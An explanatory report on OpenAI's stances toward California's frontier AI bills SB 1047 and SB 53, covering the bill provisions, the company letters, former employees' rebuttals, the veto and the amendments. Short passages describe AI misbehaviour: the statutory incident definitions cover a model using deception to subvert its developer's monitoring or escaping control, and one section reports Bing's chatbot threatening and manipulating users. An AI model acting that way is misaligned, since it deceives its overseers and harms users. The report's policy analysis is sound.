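# OpenAI's positions on California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

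## What SB 1047 would have required and what SB 53 requires

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has taken public positions on two California bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Only a handful of companies build models large enough for either bill to cover, so each company's position matters a lot. OpenAI had asked for regulation before either bill existed. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate and recommended that the government license advanced models.

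Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in the US House of Representatives, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

### Preemption and the patchwork

Much of the argument over the two bills concerns whether Congress or the states should make the rules. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so each state may write its own law, and a company that offers one model across the country has to follow them all. OpenAI calls the result a patchwork. The worry is that one model will be subject to many sets of definitions, deadlines and forms, and that the strictest state will in practice set the rules for the others.

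Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* observes that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, which makes California's law a national standard in effect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also counts frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53. At least in broad design, the three laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests.

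Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, argued that waiting for Congress meant waiting indefinitely. The letter said that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades apart from the TikTok ban, and that California had repeatedly filled the gap, including on data privacy and net neutrality. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also gave federal inaction as a reason for SB 53.

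Neither bill applies to the extent that federal law preempts it. This clause changes little, because the US Constitution would produce the same result without it. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The two chambers of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) on August 28 and 29, 2024. The bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation counts, but the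 dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

SB 1047 defined its duties in terms of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

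SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, describe when the developer would order a shutdown, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check them. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. It applied only to models and copies under the developer's control, so, as Wiener told Lofgren, the duty ended once the developer released a model openly for others to run.

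Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill's strictest provision would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

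Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have followed its own protocol fully and still lost in court.

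SB 1047 would also have required each developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm occurred. The bill would have protected workers from retaliation for reporting concerns about such risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks would have had the same protection.

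Only the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047's enforcement section. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages.

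SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The board would have had no power to license a model or approve its release. The governor would have appointed five members: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four.

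### What earlier drafts contained

Earlier versions of SB 1047 went further, and criticism of the bill is fair only if it concerns provisions that survived. *SB 1047*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, that would have received developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees under a five-member board. Developers would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and publish uniform price schedules, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a model's deletion.

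Amendments in mid-August removed these provisions. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division's main tasks went to the existing agency, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", and false certifications were no longer punishable as perjury. Civil penalties against developers now required harm or imminent risk. Calvin was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, and had an incentive to stress the concessions, but the final text confirms them. The list of remedies no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion, but it still allowed any other relief that a court thought appropriate, which might have included them.

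Other amendments made SB 1047 stricter. The final bill moved the start of required third-party audits from 2028, the date in the June draft, to 2026. It also required developers to publish their protocols, which the June draft had required them to send only to the state.

### SB 53 as enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies check the disclosures. SB 53 follows that report. After a last round of amendments had narrowed the bill again, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

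The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

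SB 53 covers OpenAI. Brookings lists the company among the five to eight that the law covers, though it mistakenly states that no existing model meets the computing threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites outside estimates that recent OpenAI and xAI models already exceeded that threshold. OpenAI (2026) has since published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the law, which suggests that the company accepts that the law applies to it.

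SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk", its central term, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

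Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company decides what to promise on each topic, but the law requires it to comply with whatever it publishes. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law does not forbid changes that weaken it.

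SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. In addition, they must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives incident reports, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a company may set another reasonable schedule.

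A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to OES, or to meet an equivalent federal rule if the agency has designated one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it "results in death or bodily injury".
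2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk, as defined above, materializes.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

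The committee's analysis of September 11, 2025 uses the law's exact wording for all four parts. The law's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider version, which also applies to general-purpose models below the computing threshold and adds property damage to the first item.

The first three parts all require that harm has already happened. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would have nothing to report under the first part. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the same theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that companies have less to file, but governments may learn less that would help them prevent later harms.

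SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The new definition excludes contractors, whom SB 1047 included.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them.

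### Unsafe conduct and broken promises

Suppose a company's own tests show that a new model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway with weak safeguards. Under SB 1047, the release would have been unlawful if the risk was unreasonable, regardless of the company's protocol. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release, and could have sought a penalty once it caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the outcome depends mostly on what the company had promised. If its framework ruled out such a release, the company has broken it and faces a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework left the decision to management, and the company summarized its test results honestly, it is hard to find a provision the company has violated. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention developers "taking due care", but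 the operative sections contain no such duty.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A large developer can be fined for failing to file a required report, even if there has been no harm or imminent threat. Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped its audit would not have faced such a fine until harm had occurred or was imminent.

SB 53 does not require audits. California has since passed SB 813, which creates state-credentialed auditors, but developers do not have to use them (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends making independent testing mandatory.

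| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports in 72 hours | Published framework and adherence to it, a transparency report for each model, internal-use summaries, incident reports in 15 days or 24 hours |
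| Liability | Attorney General could seek damages and injunctions for unsafe conduct | No new duty of care; existing liability law still applies |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

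## August 2024: OpenAI opposes SB 1047 and two former employees reply

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). At that point, the bill needed only a vote of the full Assembly and a final vote in the Senate to reach Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter and copied it to Newsom and the members of the Assembly. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that the company also emailed it to the press.

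### Kwon's letter

Kwon argues mostly about who should regulate frontier models and much less about what the rules should be. He begins with national security, saying that federal agencies are best placed to manage the risk that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He lists the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council and the defense and intelligence agencies among those with the relevant knowledge. This is a strong argument, because judging whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen or a nuclear device can require classified information that a state attorney general would not normally see.

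Kwon adds that experts on these risks are scarce. If states compete with the federal government to hire them, he argues, many agencies will each have too little expertise and the country will be less well protected. This objection fitted the June draft better than the late-August text, because amendments had already removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed its own specialists. But the bill still created a board with seats for experts, and the Attorney General would have needed technical help to bring a case.

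Kwon argues that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, while a single federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China and shape global standards. He gives no figures and does not say which of the bill's requirements would make people leave. Instead, he quotes Lofgren, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

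According to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried, OpenAI had said that the bill would create an uncertain legal environment. This was a better argument, because under the reasonable-care standard no company could have known in advance exactly how much testing was enough. Kwon touches on it only when he asks for federal policies that give developers "clarity and certainty".

Kwon also argues that the federal government was already acting. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers had made to the White House in July 2023, and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". The three bills he names do not fit that description, because none would have required OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. By his own account, the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new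 federal body. The CREATE AI Act would widen access to resources for AI research, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers and students. Kwon also writes that OpenAI "signed on to" the executive order, but companies do not sign executive orders, and what OpenAI had signed was the voluntary commitments.

In the letter, Kwon does support the bill's aim of ensuring that developers build and release frontier systems safely. He also accepts that states may write targeted rules on hiring bias and deepfakes, and may help build data centers and power plants. States would then handle infrastructure and particular uses of AI, while the federal government would handle the safety of the models themselves.

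### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He wrote that the letter was notable because it "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this to mean that OpenAI considered the bill's core duties (a safety evaluation before release and the ability to shut a model down) "reasonable and implementable".

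Wiener's claim is wrong if taken literally. Kwon objects to enforcement by the Attorney General and to the new Board of Frontier Models, and he names the safety and security protocols as a provision with national security implications. But in each case he objects to a state being in charge. He does not mention the audits, the shutdown requirement, the 72-hour reporting deadline, the penalties or the whistleblower protections. Wiener was right that OpenAI had not called any safety duty unworkable, but he went too far in treating silence as agreement, since Kwon endorsed only "the intent behind some of its provisions".

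Kwon also relied on members of Congress who had written their letters before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill. Lofgren wrote on August 7 and the California members on August 15. In a further letter, dated August 19 and published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the members acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

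On national security, Wiener cited support for the bill from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Their support is evidence that testing for dangerous capabilities would help national security, but it does not settle whether a state or the federal government should enforce the tests.

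### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

On August 22, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". They were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to the bill.

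They cite several incidents to show why the public should not rely on a company's promises:

- OpenAI asked departing employees to give up the right ever to criticize the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after Vox reported them, which the two men do not mention.
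- OpenAI's GPT-4 model went into use in India before it should have, in violation of the company's internal safety procedures. Microsoft, which ran the Indian trial in its Bing search engine, first disputed this account and then confirmed it to The New York Times.
- Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- OpenAI claimed to have strict internal security but suffered a major breach. The two also allege that it fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, which OpenAI has denied.
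- Prominent safety researchers left. One of them, the head of the team working on the control of smarter-than-human AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A month later, Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

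The two men accept that none of these incidents caused a catastrophe, but say this is only because truly dangerous systems did not yet exist. The Indian release is their strongest example, because OpenAI had a safety procedure and a model was released without it. Such cases support enforceable rules over voluntary ones, but they are not evidence against Kwon's main point, that Congress should write the rules instead of California.

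In their rebuttals, Saunders and Kokotajlo call the existing federal efforts Kwon cited "woefully inadequate". They write that the measures did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Kwon's own summaries of the three bills support their criticism.

Kwon had also asked California to leave the matter to federal lawmakers. The two former employees replied that Congress had said openly that it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, the federal law could displace California's. That possibility reduces the risk of acting first, but until Congress acted, other states could still have passed different laws, creating the patchwork Kwon wanted to avoid.

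The two former employees dispute the claim that the bill would slow innovation, arguing that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of its duties in commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. This argument has considerable merit. Anthropic (2024), a rival developer, noted in a July letter that 16 companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and that these resembled the protocols in SB 1047. But the companies had not promised to accept annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state, or lawsuits by the Attorney General, so these would have been new burdens.

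The two dismiss the warning that developers would leave California as "contrived". They write that OpenAI had made similar threats about the EU's AI Act and had not left Europe. This was weak evidence at the time, because the Act had been in force for only three weeks and its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Their stronger argument, which Wiener also made, is that SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters to another state would not have helped. A company could still have avoided its requirements by withholding its models from California, as Lofgren had warned, but it would have lost customers in the country's most populous state.

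Saunders and Kokotajlo also accuse Altman of repeatedly calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was "on the table". In Senate testimony that Warren and Trahan later quoted back to him, Altman had called it "vital" that AI companies meet safety requirements, including outside testing before release. Altman could answer that he had been asking for rules from Congress, not California, and Kwon's letter is consistent with that. But the bills Kwon endorsed in 2024 fell far short of the federal licensing of advanced models that Altman had asked for in 2023.

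In a brief reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the two former employees' account of its position on the bill.

Kwon's letter does not discuss SB 1047's whistleblower protections, the part of the bill that most concerned people in the two former employees' position. California law mainly protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and much of what worried AI researchers was legal. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that legislators widened the bill's whistleblower protections after an Assembly committee recommended it in June. Earlier that month, current and former AI company employees had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of the bill.

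### Anthropic asks for amendments

Anthropic had also objected to SB 1047, in much more detail. In its July letter, it declined to support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. It mainly wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than prescribe how to prevent them. Each developer would decide what went into its safety protocol, but would have to publish the protocol and be honest about following it. If flaws in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

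Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules, and that state agencies might be wrong about what worked. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months on a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the rules on uniform pricing and on checking cloud computing companies' customers, exclude contractors from the whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

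The legislature made some of these changes, including removing the Division and the pricing rules. On August 21, the date of Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to apply a standard as open-ended as reasonable care.

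Amodei partly agreed with Kwon about federal authority. He wrote that catastrophic risks touched on national security and that the federal government might in theory handle them best, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. On Kwon's point about scarce experts, he wrote that California could use the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was likely to publish.

Anthropic's letter did not fully endorse the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, counts Anthropic among the supporters, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company had declined to support or oppose the final version, which matches the letter's wording. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who praised Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's, made Anthropic's view sound firmer than it was by omitting "likely" from Amodei's statement that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden". The contrast they drew is still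 fair, because Kwon's letter proposes no amendment, though it mentions that OpenAI had been in contact with Wiener's staff for months.

SB 53 included two provisions that Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in 2024, the 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors, but not the new liability it had proposed alongside them. Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency rules alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", but Anthropic still endorsed SB 53 in 2025. At that time, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, though Amodei had described the protocols that bill required as "flexible policies" in 2024.

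### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. On September 9, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed it in a public statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI.

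Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Like Kwon, he was concerned about innovation and California's lead in AI, but his main criticisms do not appear in OpenAI's letter. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a company used a model in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

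Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI had asked, but he rejected Kwon's central argument. He wrote in his veto message that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said the governor could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the stated reasons were the real ones and suggests that Newsom was returning a favor to wealthy donors who opposed the bill. Its account comes from anonymous supporters of SB 1047 and offers no direct evidence of his motives. The law Newsom signed in 2025 does count against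 his objection to the size threshold, because it keeps the same computing threshold and places most of its duties only on the largest companies above it.

### What became of the federal measures

Biden's executive order was the closest thing to a binding federal rule that Kwon cited. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order, and President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025. Kwon could not have known who would win the 2024 election, which was only 11 weeks away when he wrote.

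The Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the education bill all lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. House sponsors reintroduced the CREATE AI Act that March, but it concerns access to research resources and would not have replaced SB 1047.

On August 29, 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before release. Altman welcomed the agreements and said that such testing should happen at the national level. But the agreements were voluntary, and without the Future of AI Innovation Act, no law protected the institute's mission from a change of administration. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission to put more emphasis on American competitiveness.

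## 2025: OpenAI's harmonization letter and the dispute over SB 53

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their final report of June 2025 at length. In it, they drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They wanted AI companies to disclose what they learned about the risks of their models, and favored incident reporting and independent evaluation.

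Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a much smaller bill before the group finished. The March 2025 version contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, and a Senate committee's analysis listed no opponents. He added the transparency and safety duties that summer, drawing on the group's report.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state laws of this kind. On March 13, 2025, Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, responded to a White House request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would help the government understand their models' capabilities and risks. In return, their benefits would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example,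 although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. He also cited 781 AI-related bills pending in the states, a count not limited to frontier models. In a footnote, he acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state law.

In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. With no federal preemption expected soon, OpenAI then asked California to limit its own rules.

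### Lehane's letter to Newsom

On August 11, 2025, Lehane sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The letter did not name SB 53, though the bill was then before the Assembly and dealt with the same subject.

His central request was for deemed compliance, a rule that treats a company as meeting one law because it meets another or has signed an agreement. California would consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The EU Code is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Lehane's wording, signing either one would have been enough, whether or not the developer then did what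 it had agreed to do.

Lehane's main reason was duplication. He wrote that the EU Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", so a company that had signed it would have to do similar work twice. This is a reasonable complaint, but California could have addressed it by accepting the documents companies prepare for Europe, without excusing them from filing.

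He also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because the tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047. It has less force against SB 53, which did not ask California to test models. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds concedes that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats, but argues that the state can require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

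Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 environmental review law that critics blame for slowing housing construction. The comparison is weak because SB 53 did not require project-by-project review. The bill already set a revenue threshold of $100 million. Deemed compliance would have done little for a startup that had no agreement with a federal agency.

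Finally, he argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. Three business groups that wanted changes to SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the bill concentrated on large companies. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can also build powerful and risky models.

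The next day, OpenAI (2025) published a post about the letter that made the same request with a different emphasis. In the letter, Lehane had recommended harmonizing California's rules with "emerging global standards" and discussed the EU Code before CAISI. In the post, OpenAI put national standards first, described global standards as following from American leadership, and mentioned CAISI before the Code.

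The post was closer to what Lehane had told the White House in March, when he complained that some state laws were modeled on the EU's AI regulation and might hinder American competitiveness. Five months later, he offered a European code as a substitute for California's rules. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI had to deal with EU law whatever California did. But they suggest that the company cared more about avoiding additional state rules than about whose rules it followed.

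### What the request would have waived for OpenAI

OpenAI would have qualified by both routes. It had agreed to let the federal government test its models, and it wrote in the August 12 post that it had signed the EU Code.

If the legislature had added Lehane's request, as he worded it, to the final version of SB 53, OpenAI would automatically have met all its duties under the law. California could not have required it to publish or follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send OES summaries of risks from internal use, or report critical safety incidents. The request contains no exception for whistleblower protections or for the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so read literally, it covers those too and would have left the Attorney General nothing to enforce against OpenAI.

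The effect on the public would have depended on which agreement a company relied on. A company that signed the EU Code would still have had safety duties in Europe, under a law with its own regulators and penalties. However, nomadsvagabonds argues that under the Code, information goes mostly to regulators and customers and publication is optional, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks.

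An agreement with CAISI would have replaced much less. Lehane said OpenAI had committed to evaluating "national security-related capabilities", which are only part of what SB 53 covers. The results of such tests may be classified, and California cannot enforce the agreement. For example, SB 53 gives OpenAI 15 days to tell OES if it discovers that one of its models has deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would not have had to report this to California, and a testing agreement would not necessarily have required it to tell anyone else.

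Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of "trying to gut the bill". *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Calvin's posts and calls the letter "deeply bad faith". A post by nomadsvagabonds makes the criticism more carefully, distinguishing harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and reduces duplicate paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own rules. Substitution lets one set of rules replace another. The post misquotes Lehane's letter in several places, but it is right that he requested substitution.

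The best argument for the request is that an exemption from state rules would have given more developers a reason to agree to voluntary federal testing by the people most able to find dangerous capabilities. Government experts with classified knowledge might discover a danger that a company's own published report would miss. Lehane was also writing a policy letter, not a bill, so legislators could have added conditions, such as requiring the other framework to be at least as strict.

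But Lehane proposed no such condition, and without one a company could have traded enforceable public duties for a voluntary and largely private arrangement. Calvin's word "gut" therefore fits the federal route but is too strong for the European one, which would have left a company with real obligations, though not to California.

### The clause that became law

The enacted SB 53 contains a far narrower deemed-compliance clause. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal measure must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

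A developer that wants to use this option must first tell OES. California then treats the developer as compliant with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard violates SB 53, and a large developer can face a state penalty. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

The clause leaves OpenAI's other duties in place, including its framework and transparency reports. It covers only federal measures, so it does not recognize the EU Code. An agreement between CAISI and one company would not qualify either, since it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. Guidance from CAISI on incident reporting could qualify if it were strict enough.

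SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which might matter if a testing agreement required secrecy. A developer can also meet the transparency requirement within a larger document, such as the system card that companies already publish with a new model. This reduces part of the duplication Lehane complained about while keeping the requirement in place.

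In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, addressed to the state Senate, Newsom (2025) accepted that companies should not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that matched or exceeded SB 53's protections, California would need to align its rules with them. He described the incident-reporting clause as meeting that obligation and encouraged the legislature to watch for federal standards while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". Lehane had asked for recognition of existing agreements, but Newsom promised it only for future federal standards.

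### How legislators narrowed the bill

SB 53 became considerably weaker between the summer and its passage in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which include the following:

- Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
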